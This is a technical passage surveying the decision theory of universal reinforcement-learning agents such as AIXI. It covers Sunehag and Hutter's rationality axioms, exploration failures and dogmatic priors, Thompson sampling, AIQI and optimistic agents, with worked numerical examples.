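As in the finite case, a policy π is a contract that pays V(π, ν) if ν is the true environment. If the agent's beliefs are countably additive, there are weights w(ν) such that it chooses

π* = argmax Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

where the maximum is over all policies. The sum is the value of π in the mixture with weights w, so this is the general form of AIXI.

Sunehag and Hutter assume that rewards are never negative, that the total reward is finite in every environment, and that the best achievable total V*(ν) is always positive. V*(ν) might still grow without limit along the list of environments, so they use a weighted version of ℓ∞ that divides each payoff by V*(ν), which keeps the size of every policy at or below 1. The weights w must then make Σ w(ν)V*(ν) finite. If the total reward never exceeds 1 in any environment, ordinary ℓ∞ is enough, and any weights with a finite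 sum will do.

Both spaces allow Banach limits, so the derivation needs the additional condition on prices. Without it, an agent could satisfy the four axioms and still be indifferent to how a policy performs in any single environment, including the true one.

Countable additivity here applies to the weights on environments, not to the probabilities of percepts. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* points out that percept probabilities are not additive in the usual way, because some programs in the universal mixture stop producing output. The derivation takes V(π, ν) as given, so it does not determine how an agent should value a future in which its percepts end.

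### Expected value and relative value

The same choices also have another description. Let p(ν) = w(ν)V*(ν). Then

Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν) = Σ p(ν) · V(π, ν)/V*(ν)

The right-hand side is an expected relative value, where the agent scores each policy by the fraction it achieves of the best possible total.

Suppose a prospector is in either a rich valley, where the best policy earns 100, or a poor one, where it earns 10. Digging earns 90 in the rich valley and 1 in the poor one. Panning the river earns 60 in the rich valley and 9 in the poor one. If the valleys are equally probable, digging has the higher expected value (45.5 against 34.5), but panning has the higher expected relative value, measured as a share of what the best policy earns in each valley (75 per cent against 50). If the rich valley is ten times as probable as the poor one, digging has the higher expected relative value (about 83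 per cent against 63) as well as the higher expected value.

A prospector who digs might therefore believe that the valleys are equally likely and care about the amount of gold, or might believe that the rich valley is ten times as likely and care about the percentage. No choice between policies at the start can distinguish the two. The theorem yields a unique set of probabilities only because it assumes that a reward of 1 is worth the same in every environment.

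Sunehag and Hutter note that an expected value can be rewritten as a relative one if V* has an upper bound. The reverse requires V* to have a lower bound above zero, because otherwise the weights p(ν)/V*(ν) might have an infinite sum.

They also note that the two criteria differ once the agent updates its beliefs. Suppose the valleys are equally probable and the first season pays 8 in either one, so the prospector learns nothing. In the second season, digging pays 10 in the rich valley and 0 in the poor one, while panning pays 5 and 1. The best two-season totals are 18 in the rich valley and 9 in the poor one. At the start, planning to dig has a relative value of (18/18 + 8/9)/2 ≈ 0.94, and planning to pan has (13/18 + 9/9)/2 ≈ 0.86. When the second season begins, the best remaining totals are 10 and 1, so digging has a relative value of (10/10 + 0/1)/2 = 0.5 and panning has (5/10 + 1/1)/2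 = 0.75. The prospector planned to dig but pans instead, which violates time consistency. An agent that maximises expected value prefers digging at both times, because the expected second-season payoff is 5 for digging and 3 for panning.

### The asymptotic optimality theorem of 2011

Sunehag and Hutter prove a learning guarantee for an agent that maximises relative value, recalculated at every step. They define the skill of a policy from time k as its remaining value divided by the best achievable remaining value. They use a ratio because, when the total reward is finite, the remaining value shrinks to zero under every policy. The agent starts with a positive weight on every environment in a countable class and drops those that the history contradicts. Suppose there are policies π₁, π₂, … such that the skill of πₖ from time k approaches 1 in every environment that remains consistent with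 the history. Then the agent's own skill approaches 1 in the true environment.

The proof applies Hutter's comparison of shortfalls to skill. At time k, the weighted average shortfall of the agent's plan is no larger than that of πₖ, and the average for πₖ tends to zero. The weight of the true environment never decreases, because the history can only rule out other environments. The plan's shortfall in the true environment must therefore tend to zero too.

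This argument concerns the plan the agent makes at time k, and the prospector's example shows that such an agent may not carry out its plan. Hutter's earlier theorem does not have this problem. He also rescales the remaining value at each step, but he divides it by the total discount weight still to come. That weight is the same in every environment, so dividing by it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, whereas dividing by the best value in each environment can change it.

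For deterministic environments, an additional assumption ensures that the agent's relative loss tends to zero. If the agent's plan at some step achieves all but a fraction ε of the best remaining value, then its next action loses at most that fraction. The agent's total loss is the sum of the losses from its actions. Suppose the best remaining value in the true environment falls by at least 10 per cent at every step. Then the total loss from time k on is at most 10ε times the best value remaining at k, where ε is the largest fraction from that time on. Since ε tends to zero, so does the relative loss. If the best remaining value falls more slowly, small losses at many steps could add up to a large one.

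The theorem's main assumption is also very strong. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proved that if the discount function is computable, no policy's value approaches the optimum in every computable deterministic environment. Their proof uses an environment where the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. Let γ = 0.9 and scale values so that a constant reward of 1 has value 1. Pressing "down" three times in a row reduces the value at the start of the run from 0.5 to about 0.36 or less, so an asymptotically optimal policy does this only finitely often. A second environment is identical until the last of these runs ends. After that, it differs only in that the third "down" in a row, and each one that follows without a break, gives a reward of 1. The policy never again presses "down" three times in a row, so its value stays at or below 0.5,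 although always pressing "down" would have a value of 0.81.

Both environments stay consistent with the policy's history forever, and no plan is close to optimal in both. The policies π₁, π₂, … that Sunehag and Hutter's theorem requires therefore do not exist for the class of all computable environments, and the theorem is useful only for narrower classes.

### Four principles

The axioms do not determine the weights. Sunehag and Hutter's companion paper of the same year, *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, adds further requirements that do. A program for a fixed universal machine, the reference machine, generates a sequence of bits, and the agent has to choose a program whose output will serve as its prediction. If the agent chooses program i and program j is the true one, it receives a reward Rᵢⱼ. Sunehag and Hutter impose four principles on the agent's behaviour, without mentioning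 beliefs:

| Principle | Requirement | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | the agent's prediction must be the output of a program | the alternatives are programs |
| Rationality | its choices must depend consistently on the rewards | it has a probability for each alternative |
| Indifference | its initial choice depends only on the lengths of the programs and the rewards | the initial probabilities |
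| Time consistency | it keeps its choice if a new observation agrees with it and the rewards are unchanged | it updates by conditioning |

Without rationality, the agent could choose the same short program regardless of the rewards. Without indifference, it could start with any beliefs, and without time consistency, it could later act as if it had started with different ones.

For example, suppose the task is to predict the next bit, with a reward of 1 for a right prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The agent adds up the probabilities of all programs that would output a 1 next, does the same for all those that would output a 0, and predicts the bit with the larger total.

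The rationality step assumes that Rᵢⱼ tends to zero as j grows, so the contracts belong to c₀ and the probabilities are countably additive. The ultrafilter agent satisfies the axioms on c₀, so the companion paper's theorem also needs the closure axiom. The assumption does not fit the prediction task, where the reward is 1 or −1 however late the true program comes in the list, so that task requires ℓ∞ and the condition on prices.

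To extend the argument to AIXI, Sunehag and Hutter replace programs that generate sequences with programs that respond to actions, and the agent chooses a policy. The reward Rᵢⱼ is the total that policy i earns in environment j. They assume that this reward tends to zero along the list of environments, so less is at stake in later ones, and they acknowledge that this is somewhat restrictive. Their time-consistency principle excludes the prospector who recalculates relative values, because the prospector changes plans without learning anything.

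### Fruit, vegetables and the choice of code

Indifference between two outcomes means that the agent accepts a contract paying R₁ for one and R₂ for the other if R₁ + R₂ is positive, which gives each a probability of 1/2. With more than two outcomes, the result depends on how the agent divides them up. In Sunehag and Hutter's example, a closed box contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. One code uses its first digit to separate vegetables from fruit, and a second digit to separate the two fruits. Another code gives each object its own letter from a three-letter alphabet:

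| Object | Two-stage code | Probability | One-letter code | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carrot | 0 | 1/2 | A | 1/3 |
| apple | 10 | 1/4 | B | 1/3 |
| orange | 11 | 1/4 | C | 1/3 |

Each agent is indifferent about every symbol of its code, but the two still disagree about contracts. A contract that gains 1 for a carrot and loses 0.6 for a fruit has an expected value of 0.2 under the two-stage code and about −0.07 under the other, so the agent with the two-stage code accepts it and the other agent rejects it.

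The indifference principle in the table of four principles is weaker than indifference about each digit. An agent could weight every code word of length ℓ by 4^(−ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). Its initial choices would still depend only on length and reward, but under the two-stage code it would give the carrot a probability of 2/3 and each fruit 1/6. Solomonoff's powers of 2 require indifference about every digit.

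Sunehag and Hutter limit the choice of code by requiring a universal machine to translate code words into outcomes. The resulting weights dominate those of any other computable code up to a constant factor, and Solomonoff's predictor learns because of this dominance. For three objects, dominance excludes almost nothing, because any two sets of positive probabilities are within some constant factor of each other.

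### What the machine supplies

The axioms for contracts imply that the agent maximises expected value under some list of weights, given the condition on prices and, where Z might have no interior, the closure axiom. All the weights but one may be zero, so the agent may never consider the true environment. Sunehag and Hutter therefore define universality separately. A decision maker is universal for a class of environments if, for every history that an environment in the class could produce, the probability the decision maker gives to the percepts stays above some positive number however long the history becomes. For deterministic environments, a positive weight on every environment in a countable class guarantees this.

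In the companion paper, the computability principle determines the class of environments, and indifference about every digit of a program makes all the weights positive. The reference machine determines their sizes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines AIXI for any suitable choice of weights, and notes that with a bad choice the agent may never converge to acting optimally. Even a small difference between machines can change what the agent does, as when a single extra bit changed the grower's choice between barley and the vineyard. With either machine, the grower maximises expected value, updates by conditioning and can claim to be indifferent about every bit of that machine's programs.

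## Where coherent universal agents fail: priors, exploration and traps, 2010 to 2026

An agent can satisfy all the axioms, give the true environment a positive weight, and still earn far less reward than it could have, forever. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI's average shortfall would tend to zero in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by showing that AIXI can stop exploring.

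### When AIXI stops exploring

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with a much smaller class of environments than AIXI's. A safe action always gives reward 1/2, while a risky action gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the risky action always gives 0, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2, … The discount factor is 0.9, and values again lie between 0 and 1.

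At step 0, the risky action already pays with probability 1/4. Trying it once, and returning to the safe action if it fails, is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 ≈ 0.59, while never trying it is worth 0.5, so the agent explores. If the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and receives nothing, the probability that this action will ever pay is 1/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 1/103 + 102/103 × 0.45 ≈ 0.46, which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. Any failure at step 9 or later has the same effect, because the probability is then at most 1/12. If the payments start at step 1,000, the agent keeps earning 1/2 when it could earn 1 from then on.

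Orseau's theorem covers every agent that maximises expected value under fixed positive weights on all computable environments. In Leike's version of the proof, an environment μ again gives reward 1/2 for the safe action. The other action leads into a corridor without rewards. If the agent enters at step t, the corridor is long enough to use up all but a fraction 1/t of its remaining discount weight. Suppose AIXI entered the corridor infinitely often.

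1. At the moments of entry, the value of AIXI's policy in μ would fall towards zero.
2. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, so its estimate would fall towards zero too.
3. But μ is deterministic and never loses weight, and the best policy in μ earns 1/2. AIXI's estimate for its best policy therefore cannot fall below w(μ)/2.

This is a contradiction, so there is a last entry. A second environment can be identical to μ until some time after that entry, and then start giving reward 1 for the action that AIXI no longer takes. AIXI falls short by 1/2 at every later step. Orseau called this the "good enough effect". AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour accurately but may remain wrong about the alternatives.

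### The dogmatic prior

With badly chosen prior weights, an agent may never explore. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, take any computable policy π and construct an environment that imitates the universal mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, the reward is 0 forever. They then mix this environment with ξ in the ratio 1 to ε, for a small positive ε. The result still gives positive weight to every computable environment, so it is also a universal mixture.

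For a small numerical version, let π be the policy of always pressing the left of two buttons, which pays 0.3 each time. Under the agent's ordinary beliefs, the right button pays 1 every time with probability 0.9 and never pays with probability 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the right button is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.927. The dogmatic mixture gives these ordinary beliefs a weight of only 0.1:

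| Component | Weight | Keep pressing left | Try right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beliefs | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.927 |
| Punishing environment | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Mixture | | 0.3 | 0.093 |

The agent presses left. Both components predict the same percepts for this action, so after a million presses their weights are still 0.1 and 0.9. The agent will try the right button only if the value it expects from pressing left falls below about 0.093. In general, the agent follows π as long as π's value under ξ is above ε, because a deviation is worth at most ε/(1 + ε).

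A passive predictor avoids this problem because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted. Bad weights therefore cause only a limited amount of error before the evidence corrects them. The agent at the two buttons never receives the evidence that would correct its weights. Leike and Hutter point out that this can happen even if the agent's task is to predict a sequence, with a reward of 1 for each correct bit. If π gets only every third bit right, AIXI with the corresponding prior does the same, and random guessing would do better. An agent that maximizes only the next reward is an exception, because later punishment does not affect its choices.

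A short translation between machines does not rule out such priors. The reference machine that produces the dogmatic prior can run the original machine's programs with about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, which is four bits for the weights in the table. In the other direction, the translation has to include a program for π, so it is short if π is simple. We could require short translations to and from some trusted machine, but then we would have to choose that machine. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to find a natural machine by studying how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the stationary distribution he was looking for does not exist.

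Other machines disable the agent in different ways. For an agent that takes binary actions over a lifetime of m steps, Leike and Hutter construct a machine that uses the first m random bits of each program to decide which actions to flip. Every action then has the same effect as a coin toss, so all policies have equal value. Leike gives an example for AIXItl, the computable variant, which runs only programs that it can prove never overstate their own value. His machine searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and would output an impossibly high value if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the machine behaves exactly like an ordinary one. But AIXItl cannot prove in Peano arithmetic that the machine behaves this way, so it never approves any program.

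All the dogmatic agent's choices are coherent, so the axioms of 2011 cannot distinguish it from an AIXI that explores.

### Pareto optimality and intelligence scores

Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal holds for any positive weights, so it applies to the dogmatic agent too. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose some policy ρ did at least as well as a policy π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then act differently after some finite history. Consider an environment that reproduces the percepts of this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it does not. π does better than ρ in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to contain one finite history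 and one action.

A second property seems more demanding. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to measure a policy's intelligence by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

This is the policy's value in the universal mixture, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition if the test uses AIXI's own weights. With other weights, its score can be close to zero. For example, in one environment AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If the test gives this environment a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also show that when the test uses a dogmatic prior, any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the highest score. They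 conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Someone with good reasons for preferring a particular machine can still use the score, but the optimality theorems do not provide those reasons.

### Heaven and hell

The environment that ruins AIXI's score works like the two irrevocable buttons in the earlier example. The first action leads permanently either to a "heaven", where every reward is 1, or to a "hell", where every reward is 0. If the agent doesn't know which action leads where, greater intelligence doesn't help, because the agent can find out only by taking the first action, which it can't undo.

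Choosing at random gives the best guarantee. A policy that presses left with probability p has value p if heaven is on the left and 1 − p if it is on the right, so no policy can guarantee more than 1/2. With ten buttons, only one of which leads to heaven, no policy can guarantee more than 1/10. Regret is the expected total reward of the best policy for the true environment minus that of the agent. With two buttons and a lifetime of m steps, every policy therefore has a regret of at least m/2 in one of the two environments.

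Asymptotic optimality avoids this difficulty by comparing the agent only with the best policy from its current history onward. An agent in hell meets this criterion, since no policy could do better from there. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of universal agents, therefore advises taking the criterion "with a grain of salt".

### Limits on asymptotic optimality

Even this standard is hard to meet. Lattimore and Hutter call a policy strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall tends to zero, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of its shortfalls over all steps so far tends to zero. A weakly asymptotically optimal policy can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of steps they take up tends to zero. No policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, by the argument about pressing "up" and "down".

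No computable policy achieves the weak version either. An environment can run the policy's program and give a reward of 0 for the action the policy chooses and 1 for any other, so the shortfall is 1 at every step. This argument applies Putnam's argument against computable predictors to actions.

For some far-sighted agents, no policy, even an incomputable one, can guarantee that the average shortfall vanishes. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), the t steps after step t carry about half of the remaining weight. To rule out a large reward at the end of a long unrewarding run, the agent must explore for as many steps as it has already taken. If it does so infinitely often, its average shortfall does not vanish, but if it stops, it may miss the reward.

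With geometric discounting, the exploration runs can be much shorter. Lattimore and Hutter construct an incomputable policy that is weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments. It usually acts as if the true environment were the first one in a fixed list that agrees with the history. At step n, with probability 1/n, it begins a run of about ln n random actions. In the first million steps it starts about 14 runs on average, none longer than about 15 steps. Random actions will eventually reproduce any fixed short sequence, so they expose any error in the agent's model that keeps reducing its reward.

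Leike stresses that the negative results hold only for deterministic policies. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t never stops exploring, but its chance of exploring at each step tends to zero. A random policy can therefore avoid both exploring too much and stopping.

### Thompson sampling

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, study a method that William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between treatments. The agent updates its weights by conditioning, as AIXI does, but uses them differently:

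1. It draws one environment at random, with probability equal to its current weight.
2. It follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, a period that contains nearly all of the remaining discount weight.
3. It draws again.

In the example of the risky action, suppose the last failure was at step 100 and the payments began at step 1,000. From then on, each draw has at least about a 0.9 per cent chance of selecting a hypothesis on which the risky action already pays, so the agent will eventually try it and discover the payments. The agent that maximises expected value never does. If the risky action never pays, each failure makes another attempt less likely, so the agent loses less by exploring as time goes on.

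Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments that contains the true one, meaning that the expected shortfall tends to zero. The true environment's weight does not vanish, so the agent keeps drawing it occasionally and acting well. If the agent draws an environment that predicts higher rewards than the agent then receives, the low rewards are evidence against that environment. The general proof uses a different argument, because low rewards in a random environment may be bad luck.

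The method is not strongly asymptotically optimal. When the agent draws a false hypothesis, it acts on it for a whole horizon, and its value is low during that time. In one of the paper's examples, this happens infinitely often with probability 1.

If mistakes are reversible, the theorem also limits total losses. Suppose one agent follows the worst policy for t steps while another follows the best, and both follow the best policy from then on. Leike and colleagues call the environment recoverable if the difference between the two agents' values from that point tends to zero as t grows. In a recoverable environment, any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret, so its average loss per step tends to zero. This result requires that the discount weights stay positive and never increase, and that the effective horizon grow more slowly than time.

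Whether an environment is recoverable can depend on the discounting. Suppose the agent can undo any mistake in 50 steps, but earns 0 per step instead of 1 while doing so. With geometric discounting at γ = 0.9, those 50 steps always carry more than 99 per cent of the remaining weight, so the environment is not recoverable. If the weight at step t is instead proportional to e^(−√t)/√t, the horizon grows roughly like √t. The same 50 steps then carry about 22 per cent of the remaining weight at step 10,000 and 2.5 per cent at step 1,000,000. An environment with heaven and hell is not recoverable under any discounting.

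### The cost of trying everything

In 2016 nobody knew whether a random policy could be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, showed that one can, if its horizon stays bounded. Their agent, Inq, considers expeditions of every length and is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so there is only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of exploring tends to zero. Inq also decides afresh at every step whether to continue an expedition. This prevents the long periods of low value that spoil Thompson sampling. (Optimism about the environment is another way to obtain asymptotic optimality for finite or compact classes, as Sunehag and Hutter showed in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically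 Optimal* (2012).)

In a 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues studied such agents in a dangerous world. They assumed that the agent's value in the true environment does not come arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. Under this assumption, if a recognisable kind of situation recurs forever, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will infinitely often respond to it by following any given computable plan for any given number of steps.

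To see why, suppose the agent carried out the plan only 20 times. Another computable environment behaves like the true one until the plan is completed for the 21st time, and then gives reward 1 forever. The agent's history never rules this environment out. In it, the agent could have achieved a value of 1 by completing the plan once more, but its actual value stays lower by some fixed amount. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in that environment.

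Suppose each attempt at the plan has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent. The chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is then at most about 0.00004, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. So with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or eventually has no more opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that acts freely in the physical world normally has such opportunities. The term does not fit an agent that never had them, such as a chess program. A similar theorem holds for weak asymptotic optimality if the opportunities make up a positive share of all steps.

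In light of this result, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to give up an action whose expected benefit no longer justifies the risk, though this is a defect by the standard of Orseau's theorem. They propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose its exploratory actions. If Mentee's horizon is bounded and its candidate policies include the mentor's true policy, it eventually achieves at least the mentor's value and consults the mentor less and less. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, and Mentee's safety depends on the mentor avoiding fatal actions.

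### AIQI: learning values without a model

Kim and Lee's agent AIQI, short for Universal AI with Q-Induction, has no model of the environment, whereas the agents so far all reason about which environment they are in. For each available action, AIQI predicts the discounted total of its next H rewards, rounded down to one of M levels. It takes the action with the highest predicted total, except that with a small probability τ it picks an action at random. The predictions come from a weighted mixture of predictors, updated by conditioning. Because the true total for a step is available only H steps later, AIQI rotates through N separate mixtures, with N at least H, so that the result of each mixture's last prediction is available by its next turn.

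Kim and Lee prove that for any ε > 0, suitable settings ensure with probability 1 that AIQI's shortfall eventually stays below any given level above ε. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it is enough to explore with probability 0.001, use 1,000 levels, predict 66 steps ahead and rotate 104 mixtures. No deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can achieve this in all computable environments for any ε below 1/4. AIQI also comes within ε of the best value in the universal mixture, judged from the histories it encounters.

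The proof requires each mixture to give positive weight to the correct predictor, a condition called a grain of truth. This assumption is circular, because the correct predictions depend on how AIQI will act, and its actions depend on its predictions. A known solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it, and answers at random where any definite answer would be inconsistent. AIQI is then no more computable than the oracle. AIQI also has to learn from its own behaviour. If another policy produced the history, AIQI learns the values of actions under that policy, and Kim and Lee give cases where AIQI stays far from optimal although Hutter's theorem guarantees that AIXI succeeds.

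Random exploration would free AIQI from a dogma like the one in the two-button example. With these settings, it presses the button it considers worse about once in 2,000 steps. If the right button pays 1, AIQI finds out and can switch to it. But AIQI is just as sure to press the button if it leads to hell, after which it earns 0 forever with no shortfall.

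## Optimism as a weaker form of rationality, 2012 to 2015

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests repairing AIXI by adding an exploration method such as Thompson sampling. Sunehag and Hutter instead changed the axioms. In *Optimistic AIXI* (2012), they gave the agent several priors rather than one and connected this with dropping symmetry, the axiom that an agent accepts a contract if and only if it rejects the reverse. Their 2015 paper states the weaker axioms in full and proves what the resulting agents can achieve.

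### Taking either side of a contract

Sunehag and Hutter give two reasons for dropping symmetry when an agent makes many decisions in an unknown environment. First, the agent does not accept several contracts at once, so being willing to take either side of a contract need not leave it holding both. Second, the agent may not see a contract's outcome unless it accepts the contract. A diner who never enters a restaurant does not find out how good the food is, and an early discovery can benefit the diner for years.

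They call an agent weakly rational, or a rational optimist, if it satisfies four axioms:

- **Disjoint completeness:** the agent either accepts or rejects each contract, and never both.
- **Optimism:** if the agent rejects x, it does not reject −x.
- **Combination:** if the agent rejects x and y, it rejects λx + γy for all positive numbers λ and γ.
- **Sure losses:** the agent rejects every contract with only negative payoffs.

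The combination axiom now applies to rejected contracts, whereas in 2011 it applied to acceptable ones. Under this axiom, an agent that rejected both x and −x would also have to reject their sum, the zero contract. The optimism axiom therefore only adds that the agent must accept the zero contract.

### From one list of probabilities to a set

Sunehag and Hutter prove that every rational optimist has a set P of probability lists. The agent accepts x if p·x > 0 for at least one p in P, and rejects x if p·x < 0 for every p in P. If the highest expected value of x over P is exactly zero, the axioms allow the agent to accept or reject x. The proof follows, with some details filled in.

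1. **The rejected contracts form a convex cone.** Call this cone R. It does not contain the zero contract. Its closure R̄, which adds the boundary, is therefore not the whole space, because a convex set that comes arbitrarily close to every contract contains every contract.
2. **Hyperplanes describe the cone.** Let P contain every vector p with p·x ≤ 0 for all x in R. If a contract x lies outside R̄, some hyperplane through the origin separates it from R̄, so P contains a vector with p·x > 0.
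3. **The vectors give probabilities.** R contains every contract with only negative payoffs, so no vector in P can have a negative entry. Discard the zero vector and divide each of the others by the sum of its entries.
4. **One favourable belief is enough.** If p·x > 0 for some p in P, then x is not in R, and the agent accepts it.
5. **Unanimous disapproval leads to rejection.** If p·x < 0 for every p in P, the same is true of all contracts close enough to x. So x is in the interior of R̄, which is also the interior of R, and the agent rejects it.

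If P contains a single list, the agent maximises expected value as in the 2011 theorem. Swapping acceptance and rejection in the axioms gives a pessimist, which accepts only what every belief in P favours.

Sunehag and Hutter also claim that P never needs more lists than there are outcomes. This is true for two outcomes, where P is a range of probabilities and its two ends determine every verdict. With three outcomes the claim fails, because the probability lists form a triangle, P can be a disc inside it, and no finite set of lists gives the same verdicts as a disc.

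### An agent that accepts a sure loss in two parts

Suppose there are two outcomes and P contains the beliefs (0.3, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.4):

| Contract | Value under (0.3, 0.7) | Value under (0.6, 0.4) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1.1) | −0.47 | 0.16 | accept |
| (−1.1, 1) | 0.37 | −0.26 | accept |
| both together: (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.1 | −0.1 | reject |

The agent accepts each of the first two contracts, although together they lose 0.1 whatever happens. It would pay up to 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if the first outcome occurs, and would sell the same ticket for as little as 0.3. De Finetti's bookmaker could take 0.3 from the agent with each pair of trades.

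Sunehag and Hutter reply that the agent does not accept several contracts at a time, but that alone does not protect it. A bookmaker can offer (1, −1.1) today and (−1.1, 1) tomorrow, before anyone knows the outcome, and an agent that judges each offer separately takes both. The agent does better if it judges its total position. Sunehag and Hutter's rule for choosing among several options is to take the one with the highest expected value under any belief in P. An agent that already holds (1, −1.1) can keep only that contract, with a highest expected value of 0.16, or add the other and be certain to lose 0.1, so it refuses the second offer.

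Even this rule fails in a slightly longer sequence. Suppose a fair coin decides which contract the bookmaker will offer, (1, −1.1) after heads or (−1.1, 1) after tails. The agent can never hold both. Before the toss, its plans have these values:

| Plan | Under (0.3, 0.7) | Under (0.6, 0.4) | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuse either offer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| accept only after heads | −0.235 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
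| accept only after tails | 0.185 | −0.13 | **0.185** |
| accept either offer | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The agent plans to accept only after tails. But if the coin lands heads, it recalculates, finds that (1, −1.1) is worth 0.16 under its second belief, and accepts. So it follows the plan in the last row, which under both of its beliefs is worse than refusing. The agent has learned nothing about the outcome from the coin, so its change of plan violates time consistency. The tree resembles the one that Gustafsson used against Allais's preferences.

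The defence therefore has to rest on learning. If the game is repeated every day with independent outcomes and the first belief is correct, the agent loses 0.05 a day on average. Suppose it drops a belief once the other makes the observed outcomes a hundred times more probable. This takes roughly 25 days, during which it loses about 1.25. After that, it accepts only (−1.1, 1) and gains 0.185 a day on average.

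An agent that instead gives the two beliefs weights of 1/3 and 2/3 assigns each outcome a probability of 0.5 and values both contracts at −0.05. If it judges each offer only by its immediate payoff, it refuses every one. If outcomes are visible only to those who accept, it also learns nothing and earns 0 forever. An agent with the same weights that planned far enough ahead would accept some early contracts for the information. Optimism can thus substitute for long-range planning, which is why Sunehag and Hutter recommend it. They consider the strict axioms appropriate for an agent that can optimise a plan for its entire life, and the weaker ones appropriate for an agent that has to plan over a shorter horizon.

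The axioms do not refer to learning. They allow an agent to take either side of a contract even when it would see the outcome anyway, in which case any losses bring no extra information. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that in passive prediction, people usually pair sets of beliefs with caution.

### Choosing what might be best

Sunehag and Hutter illustrate the weaker standard with options whose returns the agent knows only within limits. An agent that can get between 0.7 and 0.8 should reject an option that gives between 0 and 0.3, but they argue that it can rationally choose one that gives between 0.2 and 0.85. If every return within the limits is equally likely, the average is 0.525 for this wider option and 0.75 for the narrower one, so the strict axioms favour the narrower option in a single choice. An optimist takes the wider option because its highest possible return is 0.85 rather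 than 0.8.

How sensible this is depends on how many more times the agent will choose. Suppose that the wide option gives the same return every time, and treat the narrow option as a certain 0.75. Trying the wide option once returns 0.225 less on average than the narrow one. With probability 0.1/0.65, or about 0.15, the wide option turns out to be better than 0.75, by 0.05 on average, so the expected gain is about 0.0077 on each later choice. About 30 further choices make up for the initial loss. An agent that maximised expected value over a longer period than that would also try the wide option. The optimist, though, tries it even if this is its last choice, and even if a return above 0.8 is extremely unlikely.

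The axioms allow this choice but do not require it. An agent that always took the narrow option would also satisfy them, because some of its beliefs favour that option. The learning guarantees come from the optimistic rule, which is an addition to the axioms.

Sunehag and Hutter judge agents with separate phases of pure exploration to be irrational even by the weaker standard. MERL (Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning) runs tests whenever its remaining candidate environments predict very different future rewards. BayesExp explores by seeking the largest expected gain in information. Such agents may try an option that gives between 0 and 0.3 over one that gives between 0.7 and 0.8, merely because the first range is wider. An optimistic agent tests whether an option is as good as it might be, but not whether a bad option is bad or very bad.

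That criticism assumes that trying an option provides information only about that option. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, give a case where it does not. Two unknown numbers, θ₁ and θ₂, determine the average payoffs of three actions, and every payoff includes random noise:

| Action | Average payoff | If θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A | θ₁ | 1 |
| B | 0.99 θ₁ + 0.02 θ₂ | 0.99 |
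| C | θ₂ | 0 |

When θ₁ is 1, action B is better than A only if θ₂ is above 0.5. C measures θ₂ directly, while noise almost hides it in B's payoff. Each use of C loses 1 compared with A, and each use of B loses only 0.01, but C is so much more informative that the best strategy uses it to choose between A and B. Over n steps, this strategy loses about 8 ln n compared with always taking A. Without C, the smallest possible loss would be about 200 ln n.

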